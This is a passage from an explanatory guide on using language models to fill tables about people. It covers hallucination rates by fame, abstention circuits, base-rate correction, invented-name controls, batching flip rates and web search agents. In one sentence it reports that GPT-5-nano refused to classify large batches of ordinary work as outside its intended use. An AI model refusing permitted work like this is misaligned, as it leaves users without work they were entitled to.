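The pattern held for every model in every field. After the researchers controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. At that rate, a 98% error rate at 2 citations would fall to about 50% after nine doublings, at 1,024 citations. Few papers reach 1,024 citations, and 37% of the 1.9 million papers in the full dataset had two or fewer.

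The 98% figure overstates how often a model that could abstain would invent authors, because the prompt required names and gave no option to decline. But these errors aren't mostly omissions. When the researchers counted only invented names, as a share of the names each model gave, the rates fell with citations in the same way. The models also gave too many names for short author lists, averaging 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were invented.

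Models in the study had to name a paper's authors, whereas filling in a table of people requires each person's attributes. Namesakes make the table harder, a problem the study mostly avoids because paper titles are usually unique. But a country or political party is easier to get right than a list of authors because it has far fewer possible values. The downward slope should carry over to tables of people, though with different percentages.

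### When the model has the fact but can't recall it

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model never learned the fact. *Dreaming Up Authors* retested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions, each offering the true author list and three lists of the same length from other papers in the field. GPT-4o had named almost none of the authors correctly for papers with two citations or fewer, but it scored 79% on those papers in the multiple-choice test, after a correction for lucky guesses.

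The researchers' conclusion that most of these failures are failures of recall may go too far, because a model can pick the right team just by associating one of the names with the paper's topic. In one harder version of the test, each wrong list shared all but one of the true authors, and the score barely changed. In another, the wrong lists replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author. The score dropped, which suggests that association accounts for part of the original result, but it stayed far above chance. So GPT-4o did hold some information about these papers that it couldn't produce on request.

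When a table includes an attribute with few possible values, such as party, listing the options in the prompt may produce better answers. This helps much less with universities, because the user would have to list thousands. Making the model choose from a list also makes guesses look like knowledge unless the list includes "don't know".

### How a model decides whether to answer

Before a model starts to answer, its internal state contains some information about how well known the subject is. *Dreaming Up Authors* tested this on two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose internal states researchers can read. A simple regression on the state at the end of the prompt explained about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), while the words of the title alone explained 13%. When the researchers suppressed this signal, the models made more errors on papers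 they otherwise got right.

In 2025 Anthropic and, separately, Ferrando and colleagues published work on similar signals inside models that mark a name as familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as finding circuits that recognise people and things, and that cause hallucinations when they misfire. Such a misfire could be why a famous namesake can lead a model to answer about the wrong person.

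Nguyen and colleagues ask why a model answers even when its internal state indicates that it shouldn't. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, before the model had written anything, they compared the probabilities of its most likely first word of an answer and its most likely first word of a refusal, such as "unsure". The more probable word predicted whether the model went on to answer or refuse 97.6% of the time. The size of the gap also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, so the models' internal states did reflect the difference. Yet the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

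The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that drive this choice. They fitted every part with an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. Next they applied pressure to open all the gates, and then to close them. The parts that matter are those whose gates stayed shut under the first pressure or open under the second, about 5% of all parts in the median model.

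The parts of a model that promote answering mostly act earlier than the parts that promote abstaining. Over the first 80% of the layers, models moved towards answering even on questions they eventually declined. The later push to abstain was often too weak. Doubling or tripling the output of the abstaining parts cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% at best, and multiplying it by 1,000 didn't eliminate them. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten eliminated nearly all wrongful abstentions.

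This fits what users of tables see, but the evidence is indirect. None of the benchmarks was about people, and they used questions that nobody could answer from the information available, such as questions about a passage that lacks the key fact. A question about a little-known person's university has a right answer, even if the model never saw it. The closest match in a table to the benchmarks' questions is asking for the university of someone without a degree.

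### Correct answers that need no knowledge

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 303 people living in the EU, most of them not famous. Each participant entered their full name into a tool, picked three of 50 attributes and gave the true values. The tool then gave GPT-4o unfinished sentences about the person. Participants judged the model's top answer for each attribute and marked 45% of these answers correct.

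GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for the first eleven attributes in this table. Users of lists often want the last three.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
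| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Educated at | 10 | 60% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |

Most of the apparent knowledge about ordinary people, which covers eleven of 50 attributes, has a simpler explanation than knowledge of the individuals. Three of the eleven results rest on ten people or fewer. Almost nobody has killed anyone, so "0" is nearly always the right answer to how many people someone has killed. First names reveal gender, and surnames often reveal native language and citizenship. The participants' own reports also support this explanation. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% of the time for those who thought it didn't.

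GPT-4o did badly on attributes that a name can't reveal. It got 3 of 40 right when asked for the names of spouses, parents, siblings and children. When Staufer and Morehouse asked it for the same relatives of 100 famous people, just over half of the names it gave were correct, although they counted partial names as correct.

Staufer and Morehouse do find signs that models do more than guess. For example, answers were right 61% of the time when participants had seen the fact online or put it there, and 32% of the time otherwise. But the easy attributes are also the ones people post. Of those who chose gender, 87% said it was online. Occupation was online for 83% of those who chose it, yet GPT-4o got only 2 of 30 right, so being online is not enough for a model to get a fact right.

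The other sign is that GPT-4o did fairly well on less common values, such as blue eyes. A model that always answered "brown" would get every blue-eyed person wrong. The researchers call this test exploratory and accept that names could play a part. That part could easily be large, because Poland and Portugal were both overrepresented in the sample. A model that gave light eye colors for Polish names and dark ones for Portuguese names would do well on both groups without any information about the individuals.

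The prompts may also have helped the model answer correctly. The tool ended some sentences with the first two letters of the true answer, so a blue-eyed participant's prompts included "bl". It ended others with random pairs of letters, but as the paper describes them, these always contained a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could appear only when they began a true answer. The researchers subtracted the model's answers about an unnamed "this person", which should cancel some of this help but perhaps not all. The tool also often cut answers down to their first word, so for "educated at", some participants may have accepted "University" as correct.

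GPT-4o probably got most of its correct answers in this audit by guessing from names and base rates. It may have remembered a few participants, but the results can't show which ones. The low scores for employer, occupation and date of birth are the more useful finding for a user with a list of ordinary people.

### Correcting for the base rate

A simple formula shows how much of a model's accuracy goes beyond guessing the most common value:

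corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the accuracy of giving the most common answer for everyone on the list. Suppose 85% of the people belong to one party and the model gets 90% of parties right. Its corrected score is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33, meaning it makes a third fewer errors than the baseline, which gets 15% of the people wrong. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that only matches the baseline scores 0.

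The score can also be negative. In the audit, GPT-4o got handedness right for only 1 of 17 people (6%), probably because it tended to answer "ambidextrous", a default that Staufer and Morehouse saw in many models. In a group where 90% are right-handed, that accuracy gives a corrected score of −8.4.

The score depends on the choice of baseline. Of the audit's participants, 62% were men. If the same was true of those who chose gender, always answering "male" would be right 62% of the time, and GPT-4o's 94.4% accuracy would give a score of 0.85. A lookup table of first names is a fairer comparison, since it also contains no information about the individual. If such a table got 93% right, the score would fall to 0.20. The user should therefore compare the model with the best guess that the name and other details in the prompt allow. The baseline should be calculated from the list itself, because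 a list of party donors differs greatly from the general population.

When the baseline is very high, the score depends on a few cells. On a list of 1,000 people, 99% accuracy against a baseline of 98.5% also gives a score of 0.33, but the model gets only five more people right than the baseline does.

A single score also hides which people the model gets wrong. Suppose the list where 85% belong to one party has 1,000 people. The model could reach 90% by getting all 850 members of the main party right and only 50 of the other 150. Anyone using the table to study the smaller parties would then miss two thirds of their members. Calculating accuracy separately for each common value helps reveal such gaps.

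### Invented names as a control

The best way to find out how a model answers without knowledge is to ask it about people who don't exist. Any university it names for an invented person must be a guess or a confabulation.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) did this on a large scale with things other than people. They made 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded every combination that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and then asked models about the rest.

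The wording of the question made a big difference. Six widely used open models wrongly treated an invented item as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, which failed on a sample of invented terms 6% of the time when asked about existence and 42% when asked about meaning. A column headed "university of first degree" is like a question about meaning, because it implies that the person exists and that the answer is available. That is another reason to have the model identify each person first.

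Invented items are useful only if models respond to them as they do to real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen compared the two across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Models' abstention rates on invented items correlated strongly with their rates on rare real items (0.78) but only weakly with their rates on common ones (0.31). The benchmark contains no personal names, because the researchers removed people from the one source that had them. The result may therefore not hold for people, whose names carry more clues.

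Staufer and Morehouse used invented people as a check on their audit. They combined common first names and surnames from different origins to make 100 full names, and removed any that matched real people. GPT-4o's answers usually settled on a single value for famous people and were much more scattered for invented ones. The real participants fell in between, with answers settling on one value for some of their attributes but not others.

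A user can build a similar control for a particular list.

1. Recombine first names and surnames from the list to make about 100 new names. Keep combinations that sound natural, since a model might decline an odd one for that reason alone.
2. Give each invented person the same kinds of detail as the real ones, such as an employer and a town.
3. Search for each combination and drop any that fits a real person. This check is weaker for people than for festivals, because many real people have left almost no trace online. Even for its terms and names, the benchmark's filter wasn't perfect: a web search of a sample flagged 4.6% as existing.
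4. Mix the invented people in with the real ones and ask about them in exactly the same way.

The share of invented people for whom the model gives a definite answer shows how readily it answers without knowledge. "None" counts as a definite answer, because the model can't know that an invented person has no degree. When an attribute can be guessed from a name, the invented people also provide a baseline for guessing. If the model assigns Korean universities to invented people named Kim as often as to real people named Kim, it is probably guessing for both.

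A model can pass this test perfectly by leaving every cell blank. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined invented items most often also tended to decline common real ones more often. The list should therefore also include some well-known people whose details the user already has.

### The invented list, split by fame

An overall figure can hide differences between well-known and little-known people. Here are the same answers for the invented list of 1,000 people, split by how much has been written about each person. "Correct" includes the 30 correct "none" answers, and "wrong" includes the 20 wrong ones.

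| Invented list | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Total | Wrong, as a share of committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 190 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 4% |
| Moderately documented | 210 | 70 | 20 | 300 | 25% |
| Little known | 170 | 202 | 128 | 500 | 54% |
| Everyone | 570 | 280 | 150 | 1,000 | 33% |

Overall, a third of the answers the model gave are wrong, but none of the three groups has that error rate. Answers about well-known people are nearly always right, while an answer about a little-known person is more likely to be wrong than right. The model leaves more blanks for little-known people (26%, against 1% for well-known people), but it still guesses far too often. Of the 330 little-known people for whom it had no correct answer, it gave a wrong one for 202, or 61%. If the user had added 100 invented people to the list and the model had given answers for about 60 of them, that would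 have warned the user about the guessing before anyone checked an answer about a real person.

Base rates explain little of this model's success. Always answering "none" would be right for the 100 people without a degree, which gives a baseline of 10%. That is probably the best constant answer, unless more than 100 people on the list went to the same university. Correcting for this baseline turns the overall accuracy of 57% into a score of 0.52. For party or gender, the correction would usually be much larger.

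The user needs a rough measure of fame to make a split like this before asking the model anything. Counts of search results are easy to get but unreliable. *Dreaming Up Authors* describes a paper with no citations, "Is this tragic or comic", that returned 49 million Google results because its short title matched so many unrelated pages. Common names have the same problem, since the count includes every namesake. Searching for the name together with an employer works better, as does checking whether the person has an encyclopedia entry or, for academics, how often others cite their work.

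The split also lets the user predict the model's accuracy on a different list. If accuracy in each group stayed the same, a list of 100 well-known and 900 little-known people would have about 401 correct cells out of 1,000, compared with 570 here.

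## Asking about many people in one prompt or one at a time

A user with 1,000 names can send 1,000 prompts with one name each, or 40 prompts with 25 names each. Batching is much cheaper because the user pays for the instructions 40 times instead of 1,000. But the answer about one person can then depend on who else is in the prompt, and a longer reply gives the model more chances to skip a name or match an answer to the wrong one.

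### How one answer can depend on the others

A language model writes its reply in order, and everything already in the prompt and the reply can affect the next word. By the time it answers for the twelfth person in a batch of 25, it has read the other 24 names and written eleven answers. If x is the whole prompt and y₁ to y₁₁ are those answers, the probability of the twelfth answer is

P(y₁₂ | x, y₁, …, y₁₁).

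If the user asks about one person alone instead of in a list, the prompt is shorter and there are no earlier answers, so the most probable answer for that person can be different.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call a model separable if its answer about an item never depends on which other items share the prompt or on the item's position among them. The design of ordinary language models doesn't guarantee this. To measure how far a model departs from separability, Xie and Alanwar randomly divide the same items into batches twice and calculate the flip rate, the share of answers that change. If a model answers "yes" about someone in a share p of all possible batches, its answers in two random batches differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p = 80%.

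They also edited replies partway through to find what causes the effect. Swapping in the earlier answers from another batch changed 7–23% of the decisions that followed, and swapping in that batch's texts changed 9–26%. Both the other items and the model's own earlier answers therefore affect its decisions.

Earlier answers in a factual list may also make a model less likely to repeat a value, even when it is correct. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal workings of models answering questions with several correct answers, such as the cities in a country. The models first recalled all the candidates and then suppressed the ones they had already given. This helps when listing cities, but two people in a table can have the same university. If the same suppression happens there, the model would be less likely to give the correct answer for the second person.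 This is a guess, since each question in the study had a single subject.

### How many answers change

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating how harmful a comment is, grading a student's short answer, and predicting a review's star rating. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. They repeated the main tests on the first two tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

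| What changed between two runs | Decisions changed: harm and grading | Decisions changed: star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New random partition, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 2.9–3.9% |
| New random partition, 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | not tested |
| Same partition, with new item labels or a reworded instruction (larger effect of the two), 4–9 billion parameters | 4.2–8.4% | 1.3–2.2% |
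| Same partition and wording, with the prompts run one at a time, 4–9 billion parameters | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–0.4% |

One student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance, which agrees with the reference answer. The smallest model graded this correct when given the answer alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third.

Accuracy barely moved. The study's main measure is the chance that a model scores, say, a harmful comment above a harmless one, and for the five smaller models batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. Accuracy can hide flips because some answers get better while others get worse. For a yes/no column,

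flip rate = error rate in run A + error rate in run B − 2 × share wrong in both runs.

If two runs over 1,000 people each get 300 wrong, and 230 of those errors are the same, 140 people have different answers in the two runs even though accuracy is 70% both times. Even more answers can change in a column with many possible values, such as university, because the model can replace one wrong answer with another.

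Batching can also change the totals. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, although its ranking of the comments was slightly better in batches. A similar shift in a column such as "is a lobbyist" would change the published count.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar flip rates in a task closer to ordinary research. Two models decided which papers belonged in five literature reviews. Moving from one paper per prompt to 20 changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review. The study didn't repeat the single-paper prompts, so some of these changes could be random variation. That is unlikely for Llama, because adding a sentence to its batched prompts changed none of its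 6,642 decisions. The same sentence changed up to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so its figures are harder to interpret.

In the four reviews where at most 17% of the papers belonged, Llama also accepted more papers in batches than singly. In the fifth, where 53% belonged, it accepted fewer in batches, a net drop of 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that batching may shift the model towards accepting a middling share of papers, though only one of the reviews was balanced. On a list where few people are lobbyists, such a shift would lead the model to wrongly label people as lobbyists.

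### Why voting removes only part of the effect

Xie and Alanwar ran each batch in nine shuffled orders and took the majority answer, to reduce how often answers flipped when the list was divided into batches differently. This took nine times as many prompts, and 52–60% of the flips remained.

Shuffling a batch doesn't change who is in it, so it can't remove the variation in the models' underlying scores that comes from which items share the batch. By comparing batches that differed in only some respects, the researchers estimated that this factor accounted for 11–22% of the variation. The order of the other items accounted for 42–69%, and the item's own position for 9–32%.

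The other reason is that the share of decisions that flip falls more slowly than the batch's share of the variation in scores. In the researchers' statistical model, if half of all decisions are "yes" and the batch contributes 10% of the variation, about 14% of decisions flip. If the batch contributes only 1%, 4.5% still flip.

Taking a majority vote across fifteen entirely different batches doesn't reproduce the answers models give when asked about one item at a time. The vote differed from those answers on 8.4–17.8% of items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. Smaller batches helped only modestly, and even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from the one-at-a-time answers. But the one-at-a-time answers weren't always better. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the majority vote matched the human label in more than half of the disagreements.

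### What carries over to facts about people

In both studies, the model judges a text in the prompt. Deciding from a company's website whether a delegate is a lobbyist is much the same kind of task, so similar flip rates are plausible. Neither study tested the different task of recalling a birth year from memory.

The star-rating task was easy for models, and few of their decisions changed, which suggests that answers about well-known people would be similarly stable. For a little-known person, several universities may be about equally probable, so even a small effect from the rest of the batch could change which one the model gives.

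*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted facts they had learned. Models generally relied more on memory for better-known subjects, but not in some sizes of Qwen3. Rewording the question could also shift the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A list of other people's names doesn't contradict what a model has learned, so it probably affects answers less than these prompts did.

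The closest test with remembered facts is now old. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, asked four models to reproduce 100 Wikipedia tables closed-book, all at once, row by row or cell by cell. All three methods did about equally well on tables of up to about 500 cells, but prompting by row or by cell did better on larger ones. Overall, GPT-4 had an F1 of 17.5% for whole tables and 19.6% row by row. Its precision was higher for whole tables (25.7% against 21.1%), but its recall was lower (16.0% against 20.0%).

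That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching, because the models also had to work out which rows belonged in each table. A user with a list of names already knows which rows to include. The study also measured only accuracy, so it can't show how many individual cells would change in a different batch.

### The case for batching

The main argument for asking about many people in one prompt is that it costs less. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) classified 3,962 tweets with eight commercial models, using batches of 1 to 1,000. Batching cut the cost of tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, by over 80%. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at batches of 100, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes. The researchers consider batches of 25 to 100 safe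 for most current models.

This doesn't contradict Xie and Alanwar. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once and compared accuracy, so their experiment couldn't detect answers that change with the batch. Their result is reassuring for someone who wants a rough total and can check it against known answers, but much less so for someone who will publish a claim about each person.

Batching can even improve accuracy. *Reasoning under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Going from one question per prompt to fifteen cut their reasoning by 76% and raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%, partly because a model working on a single question sometimes kept reconsidering its answer until it ran out of tokens, which counted as a wrong answer.

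The gain is uneven, however. Over a third of R1's average improvement came from one dataset, on which R1 went from 71% to 97% and o1 gained only one point. The questions were also mostly reasoning problems. More reasoning can't recover a birth year the model never learned, so little of this benefit may carry over to a table of people.

Asking several questions about one person in the same prompt is a separate choice, and the evidence for it is better. Pipal and colleagues found that asking for ten labels at once lowered scores by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted survey respondents' answers and found that grouping related questions about the same respondent generally improved accuracy while cutting token costs by more than half. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) gave models 16 survey questions about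 each respondent, either together or in separate prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average error on a 100-point scale was 17.7 when the questions were asked together and 17.9 when they were asked separately, and asking them together used about a sixth of the input tokens.

The models in those experiments predicted opinions rather than facts, but asking about one person per prompt, with all the attributes together, is still a sensible default. It keeps other people out of the prompt, and the model has to identify the person only once, although a wrong identification will then make the whole row unreliable.

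### Skipped names, shifted rows and other list errors

*Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated copying errors by giving models all the information they needed. Each prompt contained 48 records in random order, such as a student's name and grade with ID numbers for the student, class and school. The model had to arrange them in a nested structure, so any missing or misplaced record was a copying error. In one set of 24 prompts, Qwen3.5 9B got none completely right, putting 111 of the 1,152 records under the wrong IDs and leaving out 110.

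When the researchers could trace a misplaced value, the rest of its record had moved with it 98.6% of the time. Omissions were most common near the start of the input, and two models left out records in the first fifth roughly three to four times as often as later ones. Some models also duplicated records.

Sorting the records into the same order as the output fixed all 24 of Qwen's replies. Using unique IDs cut its misplaced records from 111 to 8, but omissions remained, so the number of completely correct replies barely rose. A flat table in the same order as the user's list should be easier than this nested one, and larger models did much better. But a closed-book model has to recall each value as well as put it in the right place.

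Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, had models copy long meaningless texts while replacing certain words. In GPT-4o mini's replies, badly mismatched lines appeared a median of about 160 lines before a line-by-line check detected that the model had lost its place. Checking only the last few rows of a table could therefore miss where the errors began.

Repetition makes it harder for a model to keep its place. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters and wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. A column of bare answers that repeats "none" fifty times has the same problem, which is a reason to put a different ID on every line.

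Sometimes a whole batch of answers is unusable. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested language models on 34 political science tasks. With one item per prompt, 0.064% of the outputs had an invalid format or label. With ten items per prompt, average accuracy hardly changed, but 68% of gpt-5.5's outputs on one task were unusable, as were 72% of Gemma 4 26B's on another.

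There is little evidence on refusals. Pipal and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to classify large batches because it treated the request as outside its intended use, and they added an instruction to prevent this. Such a refusal leaves everyone in the batch unclassified. They didn't examine whether a model that declines to answer about one person is more likely to decline to answer about the next.

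None of these experiments directly measured whether a model becomes more likely to repeat a default value, such as "none", after using it several times in a column. In the closest test, Xie and Alanwar lowered all of a model's earlier ratings by one level, and 8–54% of the decisions that followed changed. This shows that earlier answers influence later ones, but not that models fall into streaks. A user can look for streaks if the names are in random order. If 10% of the answers are "none", the chance that any five given consecutive rows are all "none" is 1 in 100,000, so even one such run in a table of 1,000 people is suspicious.

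### Safeguards and their cost

Three checks catch most of the copying errors.

- **Echo an identifier.** Give each person a fixed ID, such as P0412, and have the model repeat the ID and the name before its answer. A program can then check that they belong together. This also catches a record that has moved whole, because the name will be beside the wrong ID.
- **Compare the IDs sent with the IDs returned.** Counting rows isn't enough, because one skipped person and one duplicate cancel out. The program should list missing, repeated and unknown IDs, and the user can then ask again about only those people.
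- **Keep the order.** The reply should follow the order of the names in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to sort them.

Requiring a minimum number of rows is riskier than checking the number afterwards. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open models padded the lists they extracted from documents when the required format set a minimum number of entries. A model that has skipped a name might also pad its answer to reach the minimum.

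Asking about one person per prompt makes the answers separable, which none of these checks does, and caching makes it affordable. Many providers store the opening of a prompt and charge much less when the next prompt starts with the same text, so the instructions have to come first and the person's details last.

The table uses Xie and Alanwar's cost formulas with S = 2,000 tokens of shared instructions, L = 50 tokens for each person, a batch size of k = 25, and cached tokens priced at c = 0.1 times the normal price. It leaves out the cost of the model's replies and the one-time cost of storing the instructions.

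| Method | Input cost per person | In normal-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One person per prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,050 |
| One person per prompt, cached instructions | cS + L | 250 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | S/k + L | 130 |
| Batch of 25, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 58 |

Caching removes nearly 90% of the input cost of asking about one person at a time. Batches are still cheaper here, but the difference for 1,000 people is only 120,000 to 192,000 tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI cache a prompt's opening only if it meets a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so short instructions may not be cached.

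A provider's "batch API" processes many separate prompts at a discount, often with a delay, and each prompt can still contain just one person. Hilbig sent 7,605 single-item requests to gpt-5.5 this way for about $14 and got no invalid outputs.

### A test for a particular list

A user can measure how much batching matters for a list without knowing any of the right answers.

1. Draw 200 names at random and write the final version of the prompt.
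2. Ask about each person alone.
3. Repeat the same 200 single prompts with the same settings. The share of cells that change is the repeat baseline.
4. Shuffle the 200 names, divide them into eight batches of 25 and ask again. Do this three times with a new shuffle each time.
5. Standardise the answers, so that "Univ. of Leeds" and "University of Leeds" count as the same. A value, a "none" and a blank are three different answers.
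6. Calculate the flip rate for each of the three pairs of partitions, and compare the average with the repeat baseline. Also compare each partition with the first set of single answers.

This takes 400 single prompts and 24 batched ones. The baseline matters because a model's replies to the same prompt can differ. *Padding to k* sent the same 300 prompts twice to each of five models. Whether the reply listed too many items changed between runs for 0.7% of prompts in the most consistent model and 8% in the least consistent. Long replies may vary more than short ones, so it's also worth running one partition twice, which adds only eight prompts.

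Here is how the results might look for the invented list of 1,000 people if the user ran the test on everyone.

| Invented list | People | Changed when asked singly twice | Changed between partitions (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 200 | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) | 1 point |
| Moderately documented | 300 | 15 (5%) | 36 (12%) | 7 points |
| Little known | 500 | 43 (9%) | 110 (22%) | 13 points |
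| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 150 (15%) | 9 points |

In this example, batching changes about 90 more answers than repetition alone. Small differences need more caution, particularly with only 200 names, because answers in the same batch can change together, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers.

If the partitions agree with one another but differ from the answers from single-person prompts, batching is shifting the answers consistently. The user then needs some known answers to find out which method is more accurate. A low flip rate isn't evidence of accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong university for someone every time.

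The user of the invented list could reasonably batch the 200 well-known people and ask about the other 800 one at a time. That would take 808 prompts instead of 40. If the instructions were cached, the extra input would cost about as much as 96,000 to 154,000 tokens at the normal price.

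## Letting the model search the web to fill the table

Asking about one person per prompt keeps other people's details out of an answer, but the model still can't supply a fact it never learned unless it can search the web. A search agent is a program in which a language model sends queries to a search engine, opens some of the results, and decides after each one whether to search again or answer. It can find a birth year that appears on only one obscure page, because the model can read the year there instead of having to recall it.

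The agent still has to find a page about the right person, read the right value from it and write that value in the right row. Suppose it needs to fill in where Anna Weber, a hydrologist in Graz, studied. It might open the page of a Vienna lawyer with the same name, copy the university where the hydrologist teaches, or put the correct university in the next person's row.

### Biographies with browsing off and on

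When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published error rates for biographies that its models wrote with and without web access. It used FActScore, which checks a biography fact by fact. The error rate ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models without web access, and from 1.0% to 5.7% across five models with it.

The lowest error rate fell by almost three quarters. The highest also fell, but that drop is harder to interpret because the second set of results doesn't include two of the models.

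A table will probably have more errors than these biographies did. A model writing a biography can leave out whatever it can't find, whereas a table has the same columns for everyone. FActScore also doesn't detect conflation, one of the main ways search goes wrong.

### Scoring whole tables

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) tests agents on a task much closer to filling a spreadsheet. The answer to each of its 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, is a complete table. One is a list of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. The English tables average about 940 cells and the Chinese ones about 2,000. People who filled in a sample of the tables by hand averaged 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per table.

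The benchmark scores a table at three levels.

- **Item F1** treats each cell separately.
- **Row F1** gives credit for a row only if every cell in it is right.
- **Success rate** is the share of tables that are completely right, with no missing or extra rows.

In 2025 the best system got 5.1% of tables completely right, and scores have risen a lot since then. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a lead agent to split each question among several workers, which search in parallel and post their findings on a shared page. The system first practises on questions with known answers and saves notes on what worked. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tracks every empty cell and sends an agent to fill it. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, compares search engines on the same questions in its *WideSearch* leaderboard (2026).

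| WideSearch results | Item F1 | Row F1 | Tables completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 with several agents, 2025 (Wong and colleagues) | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
| One person working alone, 2025 (Wong and colleagues) | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% |
| Web2BigTable, 2026 (Huang and colleagues) | 80.1 | 63.5 | 38.5% |
| SearchOS, best of three runs, 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.3 | 56.5 | not given |
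| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 (OpenRouter) | 84.0 | not given | 21.0% |

Agents now fill individual cells about as accurately as one person working alone, although the human figures come from only 20 questions. Several people checking one another's work still do far better and can get nearly every table right.

The rows of this table aren't strictly comparable. OpenRouter used only 100 of the questions and let the model read excerpts from search results but not full pages, which probably lowered its scores. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. When Zhang and colleagues ran Web2BigTable themselves, it reached an item F1 of 73.8 and a row F1 of 54.5, well below the original results.

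For a user who already has a list of names, these figures are too low in one way and too high in another. WideSearch agents also have to work out which rows belong in the table, and they lose points for every row they miss. But item F1 includes the cells that identify each row, which the user has already filled in. If a table has a name and four attributes per person, and all the names are right, then getting 84% of all cells right means getting only 80% of the attributes right.

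### Finding the rows but not the values

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) is a similar test of twenty agents on Korean sources, with 228 tables and 14,560 attribute cells. For one question, the agent has to find who won in each of 17 provinces in two rounds of local elections, along with each winner's party, age and vote share. The results page lists the winners, but the agent has to look up each winner's age in a separate biography.

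Jeong uses "item" to mean a row's identity, such as a province and an election, and scores the cells separately with Column-F1. GPT-5.5 found most of the rows, with an Item-F1 of 92.8. That is higher than any WideSearch result, but it doesn't measure whether the cells were right. GPT-5.5's Column-F1, the nearest equivalent to WideSearch's item F1, was 74.3. Its Row-F1 was 53.7, and 19.3% of its tables were completely right.

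Longer tables were not clearly harder. Across all the agents, Row-F1 was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30 rows and 35.0 for longer ones. This is mildly reassuring for someone with a long list, but the longest table had only 46 rows. Tables with more columns and a more complex structure were harder, and GPT-5.5's Row-F1 fell from 58.9 on the easiest group to 48.1 on the hardest.

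Accuracy also varied with the kind of value. Three of the agents, examined more closely, got 58% of dates right, 56% of names and 49% of free-text cells, which require the agent to put what it reads into its own words. Strict marking explains little of the error. When a second model reviewed cells that the scoring program had marked wrong in nine agents' tables and accepted answers that meant the same thing, Row-F1 rose by only 0.8 to 4.9 points. Some of the remaining errors were names of a different person.

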